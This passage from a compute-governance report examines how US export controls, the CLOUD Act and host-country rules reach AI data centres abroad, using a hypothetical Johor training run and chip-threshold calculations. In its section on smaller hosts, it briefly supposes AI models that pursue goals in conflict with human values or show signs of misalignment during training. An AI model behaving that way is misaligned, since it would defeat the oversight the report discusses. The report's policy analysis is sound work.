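The 54 per cent is the American share of capacity in a count of hyperscale data centres, not all of which are built for AI. Epoch AI's figures for AI compute put 72 per cent in the United States and about 18 per cent outside both the United States and China. Applying the survey's 56 per cent to that 18 per cent gives a total of roughly 82 per cent, assuming that American companies operate none of the AI compute in China. Both totals are rough, and they cover places where the US government has a legal argument for giving orders, though it could get its orders obeyed in far fewer of them.

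### The Johor data centre

In the hypothetical Malaysian case, a developer in China is training a model remotely on an American cloud company's chips in Johor. The run takes about 24 days, and on day 20 American officials become suspicious of it.

If American authorities have a criminal case, they can serve a demand on the cloud company's headquarters without asking Malaysia. The company would have to reveal who rented the chips and how they paid. If Malaysian law prohibited the disclosure, the company could not obey both governments. The CLOUD Act has a special procedure for challenging a demand for contents on such grounds, but only if the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States, and only if the conflicting law belongs to a country with a CLOUD Act agreement. The Chinese developer would meet the first condition. Without an agreement between Malaysia and the United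 States, an American court would fall back on comity, an older doctrine under which judges weigh both countries' interests.

Malaysia, too, could demand the records from the operator's local office. It would face a practical problem if the staff in Johor could see which machines were busy but not who was paying for them.

Any of the three governments could probably end the run. The United States could use an export or sanctions rule to forbid the company from serving the developer, and the company could close the account from its headquarters. Malaysia could order the local staff to shut down the cluster, or have the power cut. China could order the developer to stop.

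Keeping the run going against another government's wishes would be much harder. If Washington ordered a shutdown and Malaysia wanted the business, Malaysian officials could occupy the building, but they would still need the passwords and engineers to operate an American company's cloud. China would have even less leverage. On Mannheimer Swartling's reading, China's intelligence law does not bind the American operator in Johor. Beijing could call on any Chinese citizens among the staff, but they might break Malaysian law by helping.

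Once the model is finished and the developer's engineers have downloaded its weights to China, China is the only one of the three states with direct power over the people who hold the model. Seizing every server in Johor would not remove the developer's copy. A warrant served on the cloud company might produce a copy for American investigators, but it would also leave the developer's copy in place.

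Which states can give orders also depends on the operator's nationality. A Malaysian operator with no American business would be outside the CLOUD Act, so Washington would have to rely mostly on its control of chips. If the operator were Chinese, Beijing could claim authority over both the operator and its tenant. Taiwan and the Netherlands could restrict future supplies of chips or chip-making machines, but neither has an obvious way to give orders to this data centre. The European Union could set conditions for offering the model to Europeans, but the developer could avoid them by staying out of the EU market.

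### Does a data centre at home secure control?

Governments often argue that domestic data centres protect national interests or sovereignty. India's data-centre policy and the European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan, both of which Richardson and colleagues cite, make this argument.

A state has the power to inspect a data centre on its own territory and to shut it down. A state whose companies rent all their compute abroad has to ask another government to do either. Hosting gives a state most of what it needs to stop someone from training a dangerous model on its soil, provided that its officials can find out what is running.

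Locating a data centre within a country's borders gives only limited protection against foreign governments seeking its data. If an American company runs the site, a valid American warrant can cover the data the company controls there. Choosing a domestic operator lowers that risk but does not remove it if the operator does enough business in the United States to fall under American jurisdiction.

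A data centre's location does least to guarantee the host state's supply of computing power. The operator can withdraw its software and engineers on its home government's orders, and the next generation of chips may never arrive. Replacing the operator addresses only the first problem. In the survey, projects accounting for 93 per cent of AI investment outside the United States involved American companies as operators, funders, owners or hardware suppliers.

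## How does the United States use chip exports to set rules for data centres abroad?

American export law applies to advanced AI chips almost anywhere in the world. It covers chips that leave the United States and, under the "foreign direct product rule", chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including the Nvidia chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. The law still applies after the first sale. Sending a chip on to another foreign country is a "reexport", and giving it a new user or a new use within the same country can be an "in-country transfer". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which of these steps need a licence and can attach conditions to the licences it grants.

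BIS first used this power to keep the best chips out of China. Since 19 November 2026, the agency has also used it to limit which customers a data centre in any foreign country may serve.

### From chip limits to worldwide tiers

The controls began on 7 October 2022, when the Biden administration blocked Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, from the American think tank CSIS, calls them a landmark in relations between the two countries. A later CSIS study, *Where the Chips Fall*, finds that officials setting the first limits underestimated how far a developer could get with large numbers of slower chips. It also finds that they relied too much on the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, which a manufacturer could understate or leave adjustable after the sale.

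The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the limits a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped the test of data-exchange speed and graded chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes.

In January 2025 the outgoing administration extended chip export licensing to the whole world with the AI Diffusion Rule. Eighteen close allies kept fairly free access to chips, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained shut out. In most other countries, buyers without special status shared a national quota of about 50,000 GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, and a government could double its country's quota by reaching an agreement with Washington. The rule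 was meant to keep these countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which it set at 10²⁶ operations of training compute, as CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains.

A company could avoid the host country's chip quota if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved it as a "validated end user". According to BIS guidance, chips for an ordinary buyer would have counted against the quota. A company with national validation would have had its own allowance in that country, and one with universal validation could have imported chips without using up the quota. The company that owned the chips was supposed to apply for validation, even if another company ran the data centre. Operators therefore had a commercial reason to meet American security standards, whatever their host government required.

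The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* classified companies by both their location and the home country of their ultimate parent. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* gives the example of Volvo, which would have counted as Chinese because the Chinese carmaker Geely owns most of it. The framework also added an export control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models.

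Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to start complying with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month, amid protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

### Deals with the Gulf and sales to China

The new administration negotiated directly with the Gulf states. A White House fact sheet of May 2025 described an agreement in which the United Arab Emirates promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. The Emirates also promised to bring its national-security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent,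 to each of G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one. The department made the approvals conditional on what it called rigorous security and reporting requirements, which its announcement did not specify.

Tom's Hardware describes a draft rule that followed the Diffusion Rule. Buyers of more than 1,000 GB300s would have needed prior authorisation, even in allied countries. Buyers of 200,000 or more, in any country, would in effect have had to invest in American AI infrastructure, which the Diffusion Rule had never required.

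The United States also relaxed its limits on chip exports to China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip there. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stopped presuming that it would deny export licences for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, and began reviewing applications case by case. The rule caps shipments of each chip to China at half the number already bought for use in the United States. CNAS (2026) estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s and assumed that 85 per cent had gone to American customers, which would allow 850,000 for China. Shipping that many would nearly double the compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

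### How the November 2026 rule reaches rented chips

For years, Chinese companies could use chips they could not buy by renting them in another country. In a 2009 advisory opinion, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that American export controls therefore did not stop a data centre from serving customers in a country to which it could not have sent the chips. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies seeking to bypass the controls.

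Some lawmakers wanted to regulate the rental of chips directly. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The November 2026 rule instead regulates the supply of chips to data centres that rent them out, and BIS based it on an existing 2018 law.

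Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that gives certain companies access to a "significant volume" of computing power. In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. The companies are those headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the American list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group is therefore covered. The data centre can be anywhere abroad, and access can be direct or through an intermediary. BIS will review applications case by case.

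The threshold for a significant volume is a total of 12,000,000 TPP. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked data centres", meaning sites networked to work as a unified whole by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. A cloud company therefore cannot avoid the limit by spreading one customer's chips over ten linked buildings. The usual exemption for foreign products with little American content does not apply, so building a covered chip into a foreign-made server does not exempt it.

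Chips already abroad can come under the rule if their use changes. For example, a Malaysian operator might buy chips in 2025 to serve a local bank, then rent them to a Chinese AI developer in 2027. If the rental exceeds the threshold, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer must get a licence, even if it had no part in the original purchase.

Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which could cut them off from new chips.

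The remote-access requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for shoppers or posts for social-media users, because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption could matter a great deal to Chinese retail and social-media companies, but a data-centre operator may find it hard to tell whether a customer is using its chips to recommend products or to train a language model.

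### What the threshold means in chips

An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP and the number of H100s that would reach the threshold are therefore

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

The H200 has the same peak speed, so the answer is the same. For Nvidia's newer B300, the company's specifications give a peak of about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second:

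15,000 × 4 = 60,000

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 chips.

Two hundred B300s fill fewer than three of Nvidia's standard 72-GPU racks. Where a chip can work at several bit lengths, the export rules use the one that gives the highest TPP. For the B300 that is 4 bits, which many training runs do not use. At 8 bits, 200 B300s can do about two thirds as much work as 760 H100s, so in practice the threshold is stricter for the B300.

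In the hypothetical Johor data centre, where a Chinese developer rents all 16,000 H100s from an American cloud company, the rental comes to about 253 million TPP, or 21 times the threshold. The operator would need a licence to continue the rental. If the operator instead limited the customer to just under 760 chips, the training run that took 24 days would take about 17 months. A run the size of Grok 4's would take about 70 years on the same number of chips. The threshold is therefore low enough to rule out training a frontier model at a single site without a licence.

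The limit is on computing speed, so a customer that stays below it can compute for as long as it likes. It applies separately to each data centre or linked group, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators without any of them exceeding it. Training one model across those sites would be slow and awkward. Inference would be much easier, because each user's request can go to a different site.

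The Diffusion Rule would have let an ordinary buyer outside the embargoed countries import up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s. A buyer can cross the new threshold with fewer than half that many if it rents them all to Chinese customers.

### Five countries and an advantage for American operators

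The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre will serve. BIS describes these five countries as having a "higher-than-normal" risk of diversion to other countries, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The rule also restores older licence requirements for several groups of countries that BIS considers sensitive, including the Gulf states.

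Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this country licence if the supplier reports the shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The exclusion does not cover remote access, so an American hyperscaler can send chips to its own site in Johor without a country licence but still needs a remote-access licence to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP of them to Chinese companies.

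A Malaysian or Singaporean operator has to apply for a licence, while an American competitor only has to ensure that its supplier files reports. Over time this could increase the share of South-East Asian data centres that American companies run, and so extend Washington's authority over operators there. BIS justifies the different treatment by citing the risk that chips will be diverted, but the treatment also favours American business.

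BIS says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion. It lists possible consequences for a country, including import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the export-control system. Foreign companies involved in evasion could be added to the Entity List, the American trade blacklist.

The same document formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, which had stayed in the regulations for 18 months without being enforced. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, without which the new controls would cover much less. BIS removed the control on model weights.

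### How much could this slow Chinese developers?

Data centres that serve Chinese customers have until February 2027 to obtain licences, so it is too early to measure the rule's effect on AI development. Estimates of its effect depend on how much computing power Chinese developers rent abroad and how easily they can get chips elsewhere.

The evidence on renting is indirect. The reported arrangement in which Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in Johor for Alibaba suggests that at least one large Chinese company rented chips abroad. Investors seem to have expected Malaysian companies to lose business. The day after BIS released the rule, shares in the Malaysian company MN Holdings fell by as much as 19 per cent during trading, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). However, the fall in share prices is weak evidence of which Chinese models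 would be delayed, or by how long.

The best available chip from China's Huawei, the Ascend 910C, has 60 per cent of the performance of an NVIDIA H100, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Huawei does not plan to release a chip close to the H200 until the end of 2027. The post cites a CNAS average of several estimates that puts Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 390,000 H200s.

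IFP (2026), an American think tank, puts Chinese production lower. It estimated in March that the January rule could allow exports of up to one million chips, about four times what China could make that year after adjusting for computing power. This implies Chinese output of roughly 250,000 H200 equivalents. Even the higher estimate of 390,000 would be only around 4 per cent of worldwide sales in 2025, which Epoch AI's figures suggest were about 9 million H100 equivalents.

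As long as Huawei makes so few chips, losing access to American ones should hurt Chinese developers, and Huawei can offer host countries few substitutes. That could change. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, a more advanced chip than the American controls were meant to let China's factories produce. Every new restriction also gives Chinese developers more reason to buy from Huawei. This may matter little for the next year or so, since Huawei could probably already sell every AI chip it can make, but guaranteed customers make it easier to finance new factories.

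American sales could offset much of the effect. If China received its full allowance of 850,000 H200s, it would gain more than twice the higher estimate of Huawei's annual output. About 600,000 H200s, which may be part of that allowance, were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for shipment to the mainland. It seems inconsistent to let China buy hundreds of thousands of chips while restricting its companies from renting 760 in Malaysia. BIS says it wants to align the rules on remote access with those on physical shipments, and formally it has, because both now require a licence that it considers case by case. Whether the combined policy slows China will depend on how many licences of each type BIS grants.

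### Objections from industry and host countries

Companies had no chance to comment before the rule took effect, but they can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS could still revise it. BIS issued it as an "interim final rule", a form that agencies often reserve for emergencies, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. BIS also announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen BIS issue a rule it did not write.

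Morrison Foerster criticises BIS for making "contestable assertions" about whether earlier data-centre projects that served Chinese customers remotely were legal. The 2009 and 2014 opinions support the companies, since an operator that relied on them had good reason to think that renting out chips was lawful. The 90-day provision gives such operators time to apply for a licence, but it does not settle whether they broke the law before November 2026.

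Operators, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must now investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warned that the Remote Access Security Act and a related bill would probably also limit innovation in the United States. BIS has reduced the burden by exempting recommender systems and setting a minimum volume. These changes will help small cloud companies more than large ones, which may have to add up a customer's chips across many linked sites.

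Malaysia told its data centres to comply, but its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the country would ask Washington to clarify how the licences would work and what the rule meant for services to third parties. He also said Malaysia had received no evidence that data-centre tenants there had re-exported chips illegally, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In December he told parliament that officials could not enforce the American rules without knowing who was importing the chips, and he asked the United States for a list of importers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

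Companies are legally responsible for obtaining licences, so Malaysia does not have to enforce the requirement. But BIS has threatened to penalise countries that tolerate evasion, so the minister's complaint has some merit. The United States will also soon have much of the information he wants, because non-American buyers of advanced chips in Malaysia will need licences and suppliers must report what they send to American buyers. Washington could resolve most of the complaint by sharing those records, with little drawback except the loss of confidentiality for the companies.

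Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim's objection is harder to resolve. He said that Malaysia would not accept conditions that prevented China or other countries from investing and producing chips there. The November rule does not ban Chinese investment, but a Chinese investor who builds a data centre in Malaysia might not be able to get advanced chips for it, because Chinese-owned data centres there already needed an American licence for them. Malaysian-owned data centres now need a licence to rent many of these chips to Chinese customers.

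### Slowing a rival and making AI safer

BIS wants the rule to keep rival states from using advanced AI for weapons, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. If the rule works, Chinese developers will train fewer large models, or train them later, which could make AI safer in some respects. Chinese military and intelligence agencies would have weaker tools, and American developers with a longer lead might feel able to spend more time testing their models.

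They might also use the lead to build more powerful models sooner. The rule does not require any developer to test a model, protect its weights or report an accident. Whether a customer's rental counts towards the remote-access limit depends mainly on where the customer's parent company has its headquarters, so an American developer could train a dangerous model on the same chips in Johor without approaching the limit.

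The threshold is also poorly suited to dangers from small, specialised models. A Chinese company could match the computation behind AlphaFold 2 on just under 760 H100s in about five days without anyone needing a licence.

The Diffusion Rule went further on security. Besides setting quotas, it offered better access to chips in exchange for safeguards at data centres, and it controlled the export of some model weights. Safeguards against theft would have been useful wherever the developer came from. BIS could still pursue similar aims through the new rule, because case-by-case review lets it ask a data centre for security measures, or for evidence about what its customers are training, before granting a licence.

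## What have host countries done with their position?

In principle, a host state can set conditions for the AI that companies train or run in data centres on its territory, such as the audits before training that Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest. A neutral country might also offer a site to two rivals that want to inspect each other's AI work but do not want foreign inspectors at home.

Host governments have made many rules for data centres, but mostly for purposes other than checking AI models. Norway, the European Union, Malaysia and Singapore have all adopted or proposed rules, and none of these requires a model to be checked as a condition of using a local data centre.

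### The case for smaller hosts

Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) make the fullest argument that hosting could give smaller countries a say, in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome*. They argue that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could affect whether anyone builds highly capable AI that pursues goals in conflict with human values. A developer that faces strict rules in one country may look for another without them.

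When Abungu and colleagues wrote, leading developers trained their models near home. OpenAI, for instance, had trained GPT-4 in Iowa. They expected this to change because training does not have to happen near users, land is cheaper in the global South, and governments there offer generous incentives. Data-protection laws might also force companies to train on Indian data in India. As they expected, large data centres have come to the global South, including Johor and Batam. But the United States still has most of the world's AI compute, and a large site abroad may be running inference rather than training models.

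Abungu and colleagues propose rules that vary with who owns the compute. A government that owns a supercomputer, such as India's AIRAWAT (ranked 75th in the world in 2023), could require developers to report large training runs and pause them if the model shows significant capabilities and signs of misalignment. A host could also require private operators to report large runs and perhaps check their customers. For American companies that train in local colocation sites, it could set high fines for failing to report, inspect them at random and cooperate with whichever American or international body oversees training. Abungu and colleagues concede that American regulation is probably the main way to control American developers.

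The proposal for public supercomputers looks the easiest to carry out, since the state owns the machines and can refuse anyone who rejects its terms. A government seems less likely to impose the other rules on companies it has just attracted with tax breaks, because its eagerness for investment makes it reluctant to attach conditions.

### Norway's register

Norway comes closest to having the basic records that compute governance would need. *Forskrift om datasenter* (2024), a regulation from the digitalisation ministry (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet), has required data-centre operators to register with the communications authority, Nkom, since January 2025. According to the regulator's slides, *The new data centre regulation*, this applies to anyone who sells data-centre services or runs a private site with more than 0.5 megawatts of contracted power. Defence and police sites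 are exempt. At the same power per chip as the hypothetical Johor data centre, half a megawatt would power about 400 H100s, so a cluster large enough to cross the new American remote-access threshold would have to be registered.

Norway requires data-centre operators to report each site's location, contracted power and expected opening date, and to describe its services. They must also name their Norwegian public-sector customers and estimate how much of their electricity will go to cryptocurrency mining. Lehdonvirta and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Norway would collect basic details of data centres' workloads, but the mining estimate is the only specific question about workloads in the final regulation. Operators do not have to report how many AI chips a site holds or whether a customer is training a model.

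According to Datacenter Forum's *Existing Norwegian data centers have till July to register with Nkom* (2025), an operator can start work as soon as it has sent in the registration form, without waiting for approval. The rules cover the security of the building, its power, its cooling and its internal network, but not customers' servers or the services that run on them.

Nkom can inspect data centres, order an independent security audit at the operator's expense and fine companies up to 5 per cent of their turnover. In a crisis, it can require operators to run their services with staff and technical systems in Norway. An American hyperscaler that manages its Norwegian site from Seattle might find that order very hard to obey.

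On 1 July 2026, Norway added a requirement that data-centre operators identify their customers. Operators must keep up-to-date records of each customer's name, contact details and equipment location, and must disclose information about specified customers to Nkom, the security services or the police if certain conditions are met, according to CMS's *Changes to the Norwegian Energy Act and the Norwegian Data Centre Regulation* (2026). The government added the requirement because of crime and espionage. Foreign states had rented servers in Norway while posing as legitimate businesses, and could use the servers to attack targets there and abroad, according to the government's *An industry that contributes to a more secure and prepared Norway*.

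None of this governs AI, but some of it would help a government that wanted to. Norway now knows where its data centres are, how much power they can draw and whom to contact. To oversee AI training, it would also have to ask about chips and large computing jobs, and identify users beyond each site's direct customers. If a cloud company rents space in a colocation site and a developer rents chips from the cloud company, the site's operator may know only about the cloud company.

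In July the Norwegian government also became able to move a customer up the queue for a grid connection when national security requires it. Others may lose capacity they had reserved, but customers already connected keep the capacity they are using. A host therefore has more control over a data centre still waiting for electricity than over one already running, although Norway gave itself this power for defence and critical services, not to choose between AI projects.

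### The EU's sovereignty levels

The European Union already regulates large AI models through its AI Act, but its newer plans for data centres are mainly about dependence on foreign companies. The European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026. It was still a proposal on 18 November, when the European Parliament updated its research briefing, *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both approve it.

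The Act would create four "assurance levels" for cloud and AI services sold to public bodies. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* summarises them:

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure located in the EU |
| 2 | Demonstrated independence from non-EU countries |
| 3 | EU criteria for ownership, control and staff |
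| 4 | Full transparency and control of the supply chain, with no interference from non-EU countries |

All public authorities would have to buy cloud services that meet at least level 1 when the services are for their own exclusive use, according to Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. Member states would assess risks to decide which critical public services need a higher level, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*.

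Level 1 is essentially a rule about location. An American company could apparently meet it with a data centre in Frankfurt, even though American courts could still order the company to hand over data. Foreign ownership becomes a serious obstacle only at higher levels.

The obligations would fall on public buyers and on companies that want to sell to them. A private developer could still train a model in a European data centre that met none of the levels. The Act would therefore influence who supplies AI to European governments, but it would not give European officials a new way to examine or stop a training run.

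Some companies and organisations, mostly from outside the EU, call the proposal discriminatory, according to the Parliament's briefing. Warso and Irion (2026) argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that the proposal is more likely to preserve the status quo, partly because it treats dependence on foreign providers as an information security problem. Both complaints could prove right, because the upper levels could shut out American companies while most public contracts stay at level 1, where little would change. The outcome depends on how many services the member states decide are sensitive.

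The Act would also speed up permits for data centres in special "acceleration zones". The aim is to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a summary of the proposal. More chips in Europe would give European governments more to regulate, but governments competing to get data centres built quickly are unlikely to begin by adding conditions.

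### Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia's main domestic rule regulates AI chips as goods. Since July 2025, its trade ministry has required a permit for the export, transhipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of American origin. The requirement applies to companies that ship the chips, and does not seem to affect an operator that keeps its chips in Johor and rents them to a customer in China. Because the permits cover chips leaving the country, they also do not show who brought chips in, which the trade minister asked Washington to tell him in December 2026.

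Singapore has mainly rationed electricity and land. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019, and when it resumed, it held a competition for a small amount of capacity, judging bids on sustainability and benefits to its economy. In 2023 it awarded 80 megawatts to four bidders, including Microsoft, as Abungu and colleagues mention. With so many applicants for so little capacity, Singapore could also have demanded reports on large training runs, so the competition illustrates how much influence a popular host can have.

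Singapore's case also shows how a host can lose that influence. Companies that could not build in Singapore went to Johor, just across the strait, and to the Indonesian island of Batam. If Singapore had demanded access to customers' training records, companies that disliked the demand could have gone there too.

Singapore has used ordinary criminal law against suspected smugglers. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging they had misled server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. Fraud charges can punish lying to a supplier, but they do not regulate how anyone uses computing power.

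### Data embassies

Some hosts have instead offered to give up part of their authority by allowing data embassies. A data embassy is a site where the host lets another state's law apply to the data, much as it lets a foreign embassy control its own premises.

The best-known data embassy is Estonia's in Luxembourg, set up under a treaty the two countries signed in 2017. Estonia keeps copies of important government databases there so that the state can keep functioning if an attack disables its computers at home. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's consent. The arrangement protects government data and does not involve AI.

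Gulf states have tried to attract business by offering to let foreign law govern data held on their territory. A 2018 Bahraini law lets foreign customers keep data in Bahrain under the law of their own country. Saudi Arabia published a draft "Global AI Hub Law" in April 2025 that would let foreign governments run data centres in the kingdom under their own law, and would let some private customers have their data governed by a foreign state's law. The draft covers whose law applies and whose courts can give orders, but sets no safety rules for AI models.

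A data embassy could weaken AI oversight. If the guest state trained a dangerous model inside one, the host would have promised not to send in inspectors and might control little except the power supply. The legal method could be more useful than the present examples, because a treaty like the one that gives Estonia control of a room in Luxembourg could in principle give international inspectors permanent access to a data centre in a neutral country. Rival powers would still have to agree to put important work there.

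### Buying sovereignty from American companies

Governments that want more control over AI can also buy products that promise it. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University survey, covers the main "sovereign" offers from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. By June 2026, Nvidia had led or supported the building of "AI factories" (ready-made AI data centres) in 25 countries, often with a telecoms company as the local partner. OpenAI had 18 national partnerships under way, about half of them connected to its Stargate data-centre programme.

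The three cloud companies sell several kinds of sovereign cloud, which differ mainly in who runs the machines:

| Who runs the cloud | What the buyer gains | What dependence remains |
|---|---|---|
| The American company | Local storage and, in some products, encryption keys that only the customer holds | The company still has to obey American law |
| A local partner using American technology | Local administrators and some protection against foreign demands for data | The partner still needs the American company's technology |
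| Cleared local staff, on a system cut off from the company's network | The ability to keep working during a disruption | The technology is still American, and some systems may be less isolated than they seem |

In France, the defence company Thales owns most of S3NS, a cloud company that uses Google's technology. Amazon owns its new European Sovereign Cloud through German subsidiaries and staffs it with EU residents. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that this gives less legal protection than a locally owned partner does. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest any order to suspend their services in Europe. The survey treats such promises as an implicit admission that an order could come.

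Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that these sovereign AI products often change the form of a country's dependence without ending it. Switching from Nvidia's chips to a competitor's could require rewriting a lot of software. OpenAI's partners can adapt its models to local needs but cannot inspect or modify the underlying systems. The most credible alternatives to one American company are usually other American companies. Smaller firms elsewhere also sell sovereign AI, but most of them build on foreign technology too.

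The survey covers selected products and relies on public information. It does not show how long a partner-run cloud would keep working if the US government ordered the American supplier to stop supporting it, which is probably what a worried buyer most wants to know.

These products could also make a host's oversight easier or harder. When a local partner is in charge, the host's officials can demand customer records from a company fully under their own law. But if customers hold their own encryption keys, the cloud company cannot read their data for the host or a foreign government.

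### Limits on a host's bargaining power

A company cannot easily move a finished data centre, so a host has the most power over chips already installed. But a host that drives away new projects may soon have authority over only a small and ageing share of the world's compute.

Developers sometimes withdraw from projects. Meinhardt and colleagues report that OpenAI has shelved Stargate UK and distanced itself from a data-centre project in Norway. Norway fared better than Britain because Microsoft took OpenAI's place. They suggest that OpenAI may want to show financial discipline before selling shares to the public. If so, local regulation was not the cause, but the cases still show how little a government can do to hold a developer to its plans.

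A host also needs chips. American export controls considerably delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, and Malaysian and Singaporean operators now need American licences for new advanced chips. A host that wanted to impose conditions on American developers would have to consider whether the American government might slow those licences in response.

Finally, a host's authority over machines does not extend to services delivered from abroad. A government could forbid a model to run in local data centres, but its citizens could still use it over the internet from servers in another country. To prevent that, the government would have to regulate the company offering the service or block the connection, and it could do either without hosting any chips. Most developers could just as easily move their training to an American cloud region.

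A host that acts alone is in a weak position unless it has something companies cannot readily find elsewhere, such as a quick connection to cheap power or valuable data that cannot legally leave the country. Neighbouring hosts would be in a stronger position if they acted together. If Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia all required developers to report large training runs, a developer that wanted to stay in the area would have fewer ways to avoid reporting.

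### War in the Gulf

A data centre is also exposed to its host country's wars. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026, Amazon reported that drones had directly hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged another in Bahrain. It advised customers to move their work to other regions.

These were general-purpose cloud facilities, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues had found no GPUs for rent in either country in 2023, so the strikes are weak evidence about how much AI computing the war destroyed. They do show that an adversary can reach large commercial data centres, which are easy to find and hard to protect. The effect on investment is less clear, because Epoch AI's April warning was a forecast, not a count of cancelled projects.

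The danger weakens the Gulf's case for holding other countries' data and training runs. Customers can copy data to another continent in advance, as Estonia did, and can move some services within hours. A large training cluster is much harder to replace. A developer could save copies of a partly trained model abroad, but would need thousands of unused chips elsewhere to continue the run. As a host, Norway aims in its strategy to keep critical services in Norway or allied countries, but it also stresses the ability to move data-centre services abroad at short notice.

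## What can cloud companies check on a government's behalf?

A company that rents out AI chips usually knows who its customers are, how many chips each one rents and for how many hours. A government that wants to know who is training large models could therefore ask the company, or require it to watch for such customers.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed adapting banking's "know your customer" (KYC) rules for compute providers. These rules make banks establish who their clients are and report suspicious ones. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, expanded the idea into four roles for cloud companies: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules against them. They present this as a conceptual model that needs more legal and technical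 work before anyone adopts it.

Working through cloud companies gives a regulator fewer firms to deal with, because one cloud company may serve many AI developers. A cloud company can also cut off a customer at any time, whereas a government cannot recall a chip after export.

### What the company can and cannot see

As a securer, a cloud company guards the building, the hardware and the network, which helps stop thieves from copying a model's weights. Customers have to protect their own software and accounts. Heim and colleagues judge that a security-conscious company and a careful customer can together keep out most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. A government could set stricter standards, as the United States already does for data centres that hold health records. This role would better protect models but give officials no information about customers.

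Record keeping would require little new work, because companies already collect most of the data for billing and maintenance. Heim and colleagues based this finding on privacy policies, published research and interviews with six cloud companies:

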